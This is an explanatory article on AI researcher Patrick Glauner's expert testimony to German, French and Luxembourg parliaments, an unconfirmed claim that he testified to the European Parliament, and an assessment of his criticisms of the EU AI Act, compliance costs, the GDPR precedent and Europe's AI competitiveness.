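# Patrick Glauner's expert testimony on AI to the European Parliament

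## Patrick Glauner and the record of his appearances before parliaments

Patrick Glauner is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria. Since 2021 he has advised parliamentarians from Germany, France and Luxembourg on AI policy, especially the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which he considers overregulation. His university also lists the European Parliament among the bodies he has advised as an expert witness. There is no date or document for that appearance, whereas the national appearances all have dates and most have documents.

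### His work and interests

Glauner trained in computer science and management. He earned a master's degree in machine learning at Imperial College London and a doctorate at the University of Luxembourg. He worked at the physics laboratory CERN and ran the AI competence centre of Krones, a German engineering group, before becoming a full professor at Deggendorf at the age of 30. His background gives his evidence more weight on what engineers can build than on how a court would read a legal definition.

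In an alumni interview with Imperial College London, Glauner said that he split his time between the university and skyrocket.ai, his AI consulting company. He is its founder and chief executive, according to the Deggendorf Institute of Technology's 2021 speaker profile, *DigiHealthDay Speaker*. In May 2021 he was also deputy head of the Bavarian regional group of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), the trade association of German AI companies, according to the institute's press release *Deggendorf expertise in demand in the Bundestag* (2021).

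Glauner has had an entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, since March 2022. The law governing the register (juris) requires people to register if they lobby parliament or government regularly or on a lasting basis. In his current entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Bundestag, 2026), Glauner declares his membership of the German AI Association and describes his activity as consulting on AI and digitalisation. He reports no clients and, for 2025, no spending on lobbying. He says he acts solely in his own interest and is not seeking any particular change in the law.

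He last updated that entry on 4 March 2026. Eleven days later he signed a written statement on a government bill for a Bundestag committee. The statement is compatible with the entry, since the committee had invited his opinion, but he disclosed less in it than in the register. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Glauner (2026) told the committee that he advises companies, governments and other organisations on AI, including on political and regulatory questions. He named neither skyrocket.ai nor the association, so a member of parliament who read only the statement would not have learned that he belonged to a trade body with its own representative at the same hearing.

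None of this makes his arguments wrong, but it suggests where to question them. The association speaks for companies that have to comply with the AI Act, so its people know the costs of compliance first-hand but have less reason to consider how the rules help everyone else. The consultancy's interest is less clear, because lighter rules would help clients who build AI systems, while complicated rules create demand for regulatory advice, which Glauner also gives.

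### How a committee chooses and hears its experts

Expert evidence is what an outside specialist tells a parliamentary body at its invitation, in writing, in person or both. The body can adopt, quote or ignore it.

Party groups in the Bundestag nominate most of the experts at a hearing. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) lists the ten experts for a hearing on 23 March 2026 and who nominated them. The centre-right CDU/CSU nominated Glauner, Robert Kilian of the German AI Association and Marvin Pawelczyk of Bitkom, another trade association. The Social Democrats nominated a consumer advocate and a policy specialist from the appliedAI Institute. The Greens nominated a researcher on public administration, and Die Linke nominated a representative of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions. The committee as a whole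 invited the heads of three federal authorities.

Each group can invite experts whose views it already likes, so any balance on such a panel comes from the mix of people the different groups invite. By March 2026 Glauner had been publicly criticising the AI Act for almost five years, and the CDU/CSU almost certainly knew his general position. However, a nomination does not show that an expert works for the party or takes instructions from it.

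At the Bundestag hearing of 26 September 2022, each expert had about five minutes for an opening statement, according to the transcript (*Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung*, 2022). Each party group then had five minutes for both its questions and the answers, and the groups took turns in order of size. The committee published the written statements it had received, and parliamentary television carried the session live. With so little time, experts tend to lead with a striking example and leave the qualifications to the written text, so their spoken and written statements are best read together.

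In the European Parliament, the committee's chair issues the formal invitation. Critics have attacked how some chairs use that power. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign organisation, complained, for example, that the constitutional affairs committee's selection of experts lacked transparency.

### AIDA and the AI Act

The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) worked from September 2020 to spring 2022. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member, chaired the committee. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report, was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP Group.

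AIDA was a temporary committee with no power to legislate. It produced an own-initiative report, in which members can urge the Commission and national governments to act but cannot oblige them to. The European Parliament (2022) published Voss's draft of the report. The committee adopted its final recommendations after 18 months of inquiries, according to a parliamentary news release republished as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*. Standing committees, chiefly those for the internal market and for civil liberties, worked on the text of the AI Act, so someone could have advised the European Parliament on the Act without ever meeting AIDA.

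The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while AIDA was sitting, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act ties obligations to the risk of each use of AI. It bans a few practices, and Nikolay (2024), speaking as a Commission official, gave the example of systems that try to read the emotions of pupils or employees. It permits high-risk systems only under duties such as documentation, registration and human oversight. At a session of parliamentarians in June 2025, Voss described these systems as the law's main concern (summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement, so the Bundestag continued to hold hearings about the Act after the EU had passed it.

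### The appearances, 2021 to 2026

Glauner's first documented appearance was on 6 May 2021, within weeks of the Commission's proposal, when the EU affairs committees of the Bundestag and the French National Assembly jointly heard him as an expert. He told them that AI should not have a law of its own. The Deggendorf Institute of Technology announced the session the same day and directed readers to the full written statement on his website.

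An EU affairs committee is a committee of a national parliament that follows European legislation. It is not part of the European Parliament, but its usual short name in German, *Europaausschuss* ("Europe committee"), is easy to mistake for that of a body in Brussels. Glauner later used the German name for this session.

The scientific service that Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies had created to support its members opened with an event on 5 and 6 May 2022. Several specialists spoke on different subjects, and Glauner spoke on AI. He presented its economic and social opportunities, made recommendations and criticised the proposed AI Act, according to Technische Hochschule Deggendorf's press release, *THD-Expertise auch in Luxemburg gefragt* (2022). The university called him a *Sachverständiger*, the German term for an expert who gives evidence, but the event was an inauguration with no bill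 under examination, and it resembles an invited lecture more than a committee hearing.

In the same release, Glauner said proudly that he had advised three national parliaments within a year. The count is correct, but it covers two events, because the German and French committees had heard him together.

On 26 September 2022 the Bundestag's committee for digital affairs heard eight experts on the AI Act and European competitiveness. Glauner replaced Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association, who had fallen ill at short notice. Glauner told members that he was representing Abbou and had advised him on the association's written statement. The deputy chair nonetheless introduced Glauner as a professor, and a viewer who missed the first few minutes would have taken him for an independent academic. His oral evidence is better read as the association's case, which he plainly agreed with.

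The committee met again on 15 May 2024, after the Act's final text was settled, to ask how much freedom Germany had in applying it. Glauner joined by video link, and the chair again introduced him as a professor, according to the Bundestag transcript. The other experts included Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German startup association and Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations. This time the association had its own representative. Kilian (2024) wrote *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* as a member of its board and as chief executive of the company CertifAI.

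On 23 March 2026 the committee, by then responsible for digital affairs and state modernisation, examined the government's bill to implement the AI Act in Germany. The CDU/CSU nominated both Glauner and Kilian for this hearing. In his written statement, Glauner welcomed that the bill added no German requirements to the European ones, but objected to how it divided supervision among several authorities.

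Kilian and Glauner are connected, which matters when counting how many independent experts shared a given criticism. They did not necessarily coordinate in 2024 or 2026, and a professor may belong to an association without speaking for it.

### The European Parliament claim

In 2026 the Deggendorf Institute of Technology listed the European Parliament among the institutions Glauner had advised as an expert witness, but it gave no date, committee or subject.

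Older biographies help narrow down the date. The 2021 speaker profile names only the two EU affairs committees. TYPO3's *Prof. Dr. Patrick Glauner*, written for a software conference in November 2024, credits him with advising the parliaments of France, Germany and Luxembourg. IFF's *Patrick Glauner*, a profile for another event that month, lists the same three parliaments and adds that he regularly advises "international, European, federal, state, and local politicians". It does not say that he gave evidence to the European Parliament, which is different from advising European politicians.

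AIDA had finished its work more than two years before those biographies appeared. If Glauner had spoken to it, he would have left the most prominent legislature out of his credentials while keeping the launch event in Luxembourg, which people who list their appearances rarely do. The European advice more likely came later, perhaps after November 2024. This inference is reasonable but unproven, because conference biographies are often copied from older ones. His remark of May 2022 about three parliaments is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was counting national parliaments and would have left out the European one anyway.

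AIDA's own papers have so far shown no mention of Glauner. The European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021), the minutes of AIDA's joint hearings on 1 and 4 March 2021, lists all eleven invited speakers, and he is not among them. Those hearings dealt with foreign policy and defence, which are not his usual subjects. The European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias* (2021) announces a hearing that November with two panels of experts from universities, civil society and industry, but does not itself name them. The two March hearings were a small part of AIDA's 18 months of work, so his absence from them proves little about whether he appeared before the committee.

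Appearances before AIDA were usually documented. The committee published a working paper on its hearings about AI and democracy, with long summaries of what each expert had said. One expert was Yannis Theocharis, a professor at TUM in Munich, which promptly announced his involvement in *AI and the Future of Democracy*. Transcripts also exist, and Chiappetta (2023) used them in *Navigating the AI frontier* to study how committee members talked about bias and regulation. Deggendorf's press office publicised the 2021 session on the day and the Luxembourg event within a week. It would be odd if neither AIDA nor Deggendorf had mentioned an appearance by Glauner in Brussels.

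The record for other committees is even sparser. The European Parliament advertises its hearings mainly by topic, so a search of its notices can easily miss a speaker. Its notice of an industry committee hearing on 25 February 2026, for instance, mentions five experts without naming them.

There is no record of Glauner appearing before the European Parliament in the AIDA minutes of March 2021, the notice of AIDA's hearing on bias, the notices of industry committee hearings in February 2026, or his biographies and university press releases from 2021 to 2024. The university's statement may still be true. Its press office called him a *Sachverständiger* for speaking at an opening event in Luxembourg. If it uses "expert witness" as broadly, the term could cover a committee hearing, a written opinion, a workshop or a meeting arranged by a political group. Glauner or the university could settle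 the question by naming the committee and the date.

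## His argument against a separate law for AI

Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, argued that the EU did not need a law on AI. The book chapter grew out of his evidence to the German and French committees in May 2021. He gave four reasons:

- The draft's definition of AI took in almost all software.
- Sector laws already covered the dangerous uses.
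- The bans and the high-risk class were vague.
- The duties on high-risk systems were out of proportion.

He concluded that these faults together would make it almost impossible to develop or use AI in safety-critical fields such as healthcare. His reasons need to be judged separately, because a law can be necessary even if it contains a bad definition.

### The program that computes a mean

Article 3 of the 2021 draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could produce, for objectives set by people, "outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings. Annex I listed machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Glauner objected mainly to the last group. He wrote that the proposal would classify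 any program that computes a mean as AI, because it uses a statistical procedure.

A bakery's program might average three days' sales of 10, 12 and 14 loaves and display 12. The program uses a statistical approach for a human objective, so it meets the Annex I condition. But an average of past sales is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and displaying it influences nothing until someone acts on it. Glauner did not address this requirement for the output. His example works if the bakery adds a line of code that orders 12 loaves for tomorrow, because the program then makes both a forecast and a decision, which the draft did cover.

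Glauner warned that every company would face unforeseeable risks as soon as it used or developed any software. This overstated the problem, because a company's duties under the draft depended on the risk of the use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission and governments would merely encourage voluntary codes of conduct for minimal-risk systems. The bakery would therefore have had almost no duties for its AI system.

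Lawmakers dropped the list of techniques anyway. Article 3 of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The bakery's program does not infer anything, because a programmer wrote the whole rule, and a recital to the Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude simple prediction systems, such as a program that always forecasts a share price as the historical average. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on the Commission's reading Glauner's program is no longer AI, even with the extra line of code.

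The new wording is narrower but no clearer. At a press briefing in early 2026, Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna who had worked on the Act in its early stages, called the definition completely unclear, according to the transcript in the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. She said that lawmakers had borrowed it from the OECD, which never intended it to define the scope of a law, and that the Commission's guidelines had added to the confusion by contradicting themselves. Glauner agreed. He had helped write a legal commentary that took 20 or 30 pages to explain the definition, which is only a few lines long.

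The uncertainty matters for credit scoring, for example. Lenders have long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate a borrower's probability of default. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, yet the guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI. A lender using such a model could reasonably conclude from the guidelines that it is AI or that it isn't.

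Suppose an employer uses a program to average three test scores and reject every applicant below 60. The 2021 draft of the AI Act would have treated the program as AI and, because it selects job applicants, as high-risk. The final Act probably doesn't cover it, although the rejected applicants are no better off. This supports Glauner's view that the law should regulate uses and not tools. But a law that regulated the use of software in hiring would cover more programs than the AI Act does.

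### What sector law covers and what it misses

Glauner preferred vertical regulation, meaning separate rules for each sector or use, to horizontal regulation, meaning one set of rules for a technology wherever people use it. He argued that laws on medicine, aviation and nuclear power already govern dangerous systems, largely regardless of whether hardware or software performs a function. AI is usually a small part of such a system. Adding a horizontal law would blur responsibilities and might impose duplicate or contradictory requirements, for example in automated lending. He accepted new rules only for novel uses that no existing law covered, and cited the German AI Association and Bitkom in support.

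This argument is convincing for machines, since an aircraft maker has to satisfy the aviation authority whether or not the autopilot contains a neural network. It is much less convincing for decisions about people, since no safety authority certifies hiring software before an employer buys it. According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023), the draft's high-risk list included employment, education, essential public services, policing, migration and the courts.

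EU law forbids discrimination in hiring, and the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. But anti-discrimination law works mainly through complaints after the event, and an applicant who never learns that a program ranked her has little reason to complain. Unlike anti-discrimination law, the AI Act puts duties on the provider before the sale, including checks on the training data, documentation and arrangements for human oversight.

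Glauner's argument is stronger for credit. At the hearing in May 2024, Kilian told the committee that German banking rules had for years required every bank to validate and test AI in its credit-risk models, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies on it heavily. But banking rules exist chiefly to protect banks from bad loans, and a model that predicts defaults well can still treat some groups of applicants unfairly. Lina Ehrig, speaking for the consumer organisations, said that the Act gave people the right to an explanation of AI decisions and to complain to the authorities.

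Kilian Groß defended the horizontal approach for the Commission at the same hearing. He described the Act as product legislation that covers all sectors, never goes further than the risk requires and creates a single market for AI. Wendehorst also thought treating AI as an ordinary product was workable, provided the law recognised that AI creates risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety.

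Supporters and opponents of a separate AI law can both cite ChatGPT as evidence. The 2021 draft had no rules for large language models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. Glauner took this as proof that a law about a technology is out of date as soon as parliament passes it. But each sector's regulator would have had the same problem, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector and its developer cannot know every use in advance. Glauner has not explained which sector's rules would apply to the developer of such a model.

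### The bans

The draft banned two forms of manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by police. Glauner argued that the bans were so broad that nobody could be sure what they covered. For example, he said the ban on manipulation might outlaw a search engine with an unrepresentative database, because of the effect of its results.

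The text does not support Glauner's claim, because the ban applied only to subliminal techniques intended to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A skewed database meets none of these conditions by itself.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, both legal scholars, made the opposite criticism. They thought the manipulation bans were so narrow that they might have little practical effect, because harm often builds up without any single serious event, and a vendor could avoid the bans by selling a general system for the customer to configure. They said the Commission's own example, an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, bordered on the fantastical.

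Glauner suspected that criminal law or the GDPR already prohibited the practices the Commission proposed to ban, and he wanted it to check. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly concluded that the manipulation bans added little to EU consumer law. By early 2026 Glauner had softened his position, telling journalists that the bans were manageable and that companies should go ahead and use AI.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and the price of compliance

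The draft required providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation, register stand-alone systems in an EU database, and report serious incidents and malfunctions. Glauner called these requirements comparable to those for operating a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft.

The paperwork for high-risk AI is similar in kind to that for nuclear reactors and aircraft, but the control is different. A reactor operator needs a licence from the state and an aircraft maker needs a type certificate, whereas most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI assess their own systems. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law, told the Bundestag committee in 2024 that there were hardly any cases yet for formal assessment by an outside body. Kilian agreed that companies could assess their systems in-house, but warned that they had no experience of it. In healthcare, Glauner's main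 example, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if medical-device law already requires an outside assessment. That assessment, the closest equivalent to aviation's inspections, therefore comes from the sector law he prefers.

Published estimates make it possible to test the comparison in euros. For a study commissioned by the Commission in 2021, Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS and colleagues estimated what one high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would add each year:

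| Requirement | Cost per year |
|---|---:|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. In its proposal, the Commission used lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which add up to €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the development cost. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

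The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, estimated in 2021 that a smaller company using one high-risk system could pay far more, up to €400,000. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures a provider must maintain. Renda's team had put this at up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run, or €401,400 in the first year, more than twice the price of the AI system. The team replied that many companies already had such procedures, that a company sets them up once and not for each product, and that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

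Both calculations can be right, for different companies. A large manufacturer with established procedures might add about a tenth to the cost of a project, while a start-up with one product and no procedures could spend more on compliance than on development. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the startup association told the committee that a young company's first five employees should not be working on compliance. Glauner's point about small firms is therefore well supported, but even the highest of these estimates does not make high-risk AI "nearly impossible", and none shows a regulatory burden comparable to that of a reactor or an airliner. All the estimates are forecasts based on the 2021 draft, and nobody has measured the real cost because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

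Glauner also wrote that the authorities would have to invest hundreds of billions of euros in infrastructure to use their powers of access to data and documentation, but he showed no calculation. Groß said in 2024 that the Commission's new AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would have about 100 staff. National authorities need staff too, but not on a scale that would cost hundreds of billions.

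### Liability, transition and military use

Glauner said the draft did not adequately address liability, transitional arrangements or military applications. The draft did deal with the last two. It exempted most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design or purpose changed significantly, and it excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

The final Act keeps both solutions and extends the exclusion to defence and national security. Its obligations started in stages, with the bans applying after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after a year. The EU still has no rules for military AI. Büttner-Thiel's association proposed independent oversight bodies for the armed forces and intelligence services because the Act leaves them out.

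He identified a real gap on liability. The Act does not specify who must compensate people harmed by an AI system. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the unfair refusal of a job or loan.

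He also complained that the Commission had toned down its earlier plans on social networks, where he saw a realistic danger of AI influencing society. He wanted the draft to do more on that subject, which is odd given his general case against it.

### From no law to checklists

His tone had not changed by 2022, when he warned of "massive" overregulation in a press release carried by the science news service idw. In May 2024, with the final text settled, he told the Bundestag that he was still firmly convinced nobody needed the Act, because AI did not operate in a legal vacuum. It had grown from 120 pages to 450, he said, and the definition was still vague. (The page count depends on the layout. The same law takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal.)

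But he now gave most of his time to making the law work. Companies were making investment decisions for years ahead and needed clarity quickly. He asked for standards and checklists, and for supervisors who knew farming or mechanical engineering. He opposed a single AI authority for everything and did not want data protection or consumer protection bodies in charge. He expected more trouble from private lawsuits than from regulators, and said that some law firms were already spreading fear on LinkedIn to win clients. He thought lawmakers should keep the Act under constant review and repeal it if necessary.

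By then he was more hostile to the Act than his trade association, the KI Bundesverband. In January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024) also criticised the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage by leaving companies uncertain for months. Interviewees for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) were broadly positive about the Act, although such interviews cannot show how common a view is among companies.

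In his written statement of March 2026, the most practical of the series, Glauner asked the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), Germany's lead supervisor for the Act, to work with the other authorities on checklists, guidance for each sector, examples of good practice and named contacts. He also wanted the authorities to have enough staff and money. At the press briefing he said companies needed a few pages they could work through to be perhaps 95% sure they complied. When asked there for an example of the harm the Act was doing, he described companies that gave up on AI out of fear, but he named no company or product.

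He had become more doubtful about regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes for testing AI. In 2024 he wanted Germany to start them early, even though they did not lower the Act's requirements and only allowed the authority to waive penalties. In 2026 he argued that experience abroad showed limited benefits for the effort involved, but he did not name a country. Büttner-Thiel had been more hopeful, suggesting that sandboxes might speed up the process for start-ups.

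Glauner's request for a single contact point is hard to reconcile with the vertical regulation he has recommended since 2021, which necessarily produces several regulators. He praised the German bill for using the expertise of existing sector authorities, yet he objected to divided supervision because start-ups would prefer a country with a single contact point. One office could receive every enquiry and pass it to the right specialist, and his call for the Federal Network Agency to act as the central contact suggests he has this in mind. But a company whose product falls under two sector laws would still have to satisfy two authorities.

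### The Digital Omnibus

In the same statement he urged lawmakers to use the Digital Omnibus, then still under negotiation, to question the Act fundamentally. They used it mainly to delay the Act's requirements. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety law.

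The delay addresses a practical complaint by giving companies more time to prepare. Kilian had said in 2024 that the technical standards had to be ready by autumn 2025 for companies to have enough time. They were not, and Wendehorst called the resulting position unreasonable for industry. But the delay does not provide the quick clarity Glauner asked for, because companies must also wait longer to see how authorities apply the rules.

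The Commission's Omnibus proposal also relaxed companies' duty to train their staff in AI. It gave the AI Office supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models and of AI in very large online platforms. Glauner wanted to go further and merge the AI Office with the Commission unit that oversees those platforms. The proposal did not address his central objections, since it kept the existing definition of an AI system and the horizontal structure.

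The Omnibus went directly against Glauner's position on one point by banning AI "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Glauner had told journalists at a briefing that if the law on deepfakes had a gap, lawmakers should close it without reference to AI, because people have manipulated photographs since photography began. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the same briefing, favoured a specific ban and pointed out that thousands of models made for this purpose were already available online.

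## His argument about competition with the US and China and about data

Glauner also argued that strict AI rules would strengthen the American and Chinese companies that Europe wants to catch up with. He reasoned that complying with a law requires lawyers, engineers and documentation, which cost roughly the same however much a company sells. Large foreign companies can afford them but smaller European companies can't, so the rules hurt the smaller companies most. In his 2021 chapter, he added that the large companies can also pay fines or avoid them through long court cases. He expected Chinese corporations in particular to push European companies out of the market or buy them, in every sector, in the medium term.

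At the September 2022 hearing, Glauner argued to the committee that every sector was at risk because AI automates human decisions, so a country that is good at AI can lead in any industry. He said China's heavy investment would eventually hurt Germany's core industries, at the same time as many German engineers retire.

### Who can afford to comply

At the highest estimate, compliance costs about €400,000 in the first year. That is 40% of revenue for a start-up with sales of €1 million, but 0.004% for a company with sales of €10 billion.

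This supports Glauner's point about company size, but not by itself his point about nationality. SAP and Siemens gain the same advantage over a Munich start-up as Google does, and a small American company selling hiring software in Germany has the same problem as its German rival. An American start-up, however, can grow at home for years before it sells in Europe, while a European one usually faces the rules from its first customer. Glauner's argument needs this further step, which he did not spell out.

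Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, came closer to making this case at the same hearing. He said comparable companies in the US and China did not face such hurdles, and Amazon's cloud business could easily hire whole teams to handle the paperwork. He thought this was one reason big technology companies favoured regulation. He said exemptions for start-ups were of limited use to him because his customers had to meet the full requirements and passed them on to their suppliers.

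Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, replied that Chinese and American companies must obey the Act if they want to sell in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected large American companies to comply, and sometimes to sell the compliant version elsewhere because maintaining two versions costs more. But Muller's reply does not solve the problem of fixed costs, which make the same duties a heavier burden for some companies than for others.

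The damage also depends on how many companies have to pay. Glauner told the committee that the high-risk class would probably approach 100% of AI systems, because even a Google search could in theory cause psychological harm. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members sell technical inspections, cited 5% to 15%, the same range as Renda's team. The share under the draft was much closer to Bühler's figure, because the draft listed the high-risk uses and web search was not among them.

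Lawmakers later eased the burden on small companies. The final Act gives them priority access to sandboxes and lower maximum fines, and lets the smallest use a simpler quality management system. For general-purpose models, the heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ training calculations, which exempts most small developers from them.

They also addressed a concern about open-source software that Glauner raised in 2022. Citing Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, he warned that his students could become liable if they published a simple statistical model and a stranger misused it. The final Act exempts most free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency requirements.

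One of his proposals would have raised fixed costs. Commission officials had told him that without an EU law there would soon be more than 20 national ones. "Das ist doch nicht schlecht" ("That's not bad"), he told the committee, because European countries would then compete with one another. But a start-up selling in ten countries might have to study ten laws, which is hardest for the companies he wanted to protect.

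He defended the idea by pointing to uneven enforcement of the GDPR. He said Luxembourg's data protection authority had five employees who did not care about anything, so companies moved their headquarters there. But in July 2021 the authority had fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR. A Luxembourg court took until March 2025 to reject Amazon's first appeal. The case contradicts his description of the authority but supports his point that rich companies can delay a penalty for years.

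### The GDPR as a precedent

Glauner's main evidence was the GDPR. He wrote that one of its goals was to limit the power of American cloud providers and strengthen European companies, but that it had done the opposite. Some politicians did have that goal, but the regulation's stated aims are to protect people's data and let data move freely within the EU.

He cited only an opinion column by Leonid Bershidsky of Bloomberg for the result. His reference list dates the column to 2021, but its web address shows that it appeared on 14 November 2018, less than six months after the GDPR began to apply. That was too early to know the regulation's lasting effects. Economists have since studied them, and their findings support Glauner better than the column does.

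*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much they depended on EU customers, before and after 2018. Companies that depended on EU customers lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Glauner's argument predicts this pattern.

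Market concentration also rose, at least for a time. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

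*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. This suggests that the rules discouraged small developers, but it does not show whether European developers lost more than American ones.

Jia, Jin and Wagman tested the role of nationality more directly in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) by comparing funding for young technology companies in the EU and the US. An early version found that, relative to the US, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. These figures cover only the first months of the law, when investors were least certain how authorities would apply it.

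None of these studies measured what happened to cloud providers, the companies Glauner named. According to Synergy Research Group (2025), European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then held steady, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70%. The timing fits his account, but the American companies' enormous spending on data centres could explain the decline equally well.

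The GDPR is a reasonable warning for the AI Act, but probably an exaggerated one, because almost every company handles personal data and far fewer sell high-risk AI.

### Where Europe stands and why

As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. Europe was already far behind before most of the Act applied. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from the US in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Act's high-risk duties can't have caused the gap, because they don't apply yet. Fear of future rules may have put off some investors, but other causes are easier to measure.

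According to the same report, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the US, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK. In September 2025 the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up, while Anthropic raised $13 billion. A compliance bill of €400,000 could ruin a small company, but it explains almost none of the difference between those two funding rounds.

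Computing power is just as unevenly distributed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the US had about 75% of the computing performance in its worldwide sample and China 15%. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025), a think tank, pointed out that even a good European model needs computing capacity and cloud services that are almost entirely under American control. Its example was Mistral, which had turned to Microsoft to reach a broad user base. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, found that large international companies dominated language models, computing infrastructure and data platforms.

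The EU's single market is also incomplete. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between member states were equivalent to a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. A European start-up faces different languages, tax systems and company laws as it expands, while an American one begins with a home market of more than 300 million people. This fragmentation is the strongest argument for a common AI law over Glauner's 27 competing ones.

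Europe's weakness is less obvious in research. The EU produced 37% of the combined AI publications of the EU, China and the US from 2005 to 2015, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI under pressure*. By 2021 its share had fallen to 30%, behind China's 42% but ahead of the US's 28%. So the US built its lead in companies and products without leading in the number of papers.

By early 2026 Glauner's account had become broader and more convincing. Citing studies he had carried out with partners, he told journalists at the Science Media Center briefing that Germany ranked about fifth in the world for the number of AI companies and, on some measures, seventh for research, innovation and experts. He said regulation made innovation harder in places, but that energy costs were a problem for large language models and that many start-ups moved to the US partly because venture capital was easier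 to raise there.

He blamed a law that, he said, barred German insurers from investing any of the trillions they manage in venture capital. EU insurance rules do allow such investments, but discourage them by making insurers hold more capital against risky shares than against government bonds. His proposal to loosen the rules would address a real shortage of venture capital, although insurers must still be able to pay their customers when start-ups fail.

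Glauner told the journalists that AI is much more than large language models, and praised medium-sized German manufacturers that build AI into everyday products such as coffee machines. Fraunhofer also thought Germany could stand out in industrial AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's report *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, which includes an interview with Glauner on economics, described an opportunity for European companies that adapt language models to particular industries, because ChatGPT only partly fitted German routines and laws.

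But many European companies do not use AI. The European Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025) described AI development and adoption in the EU as still limited. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

### What authorities may demand from companies

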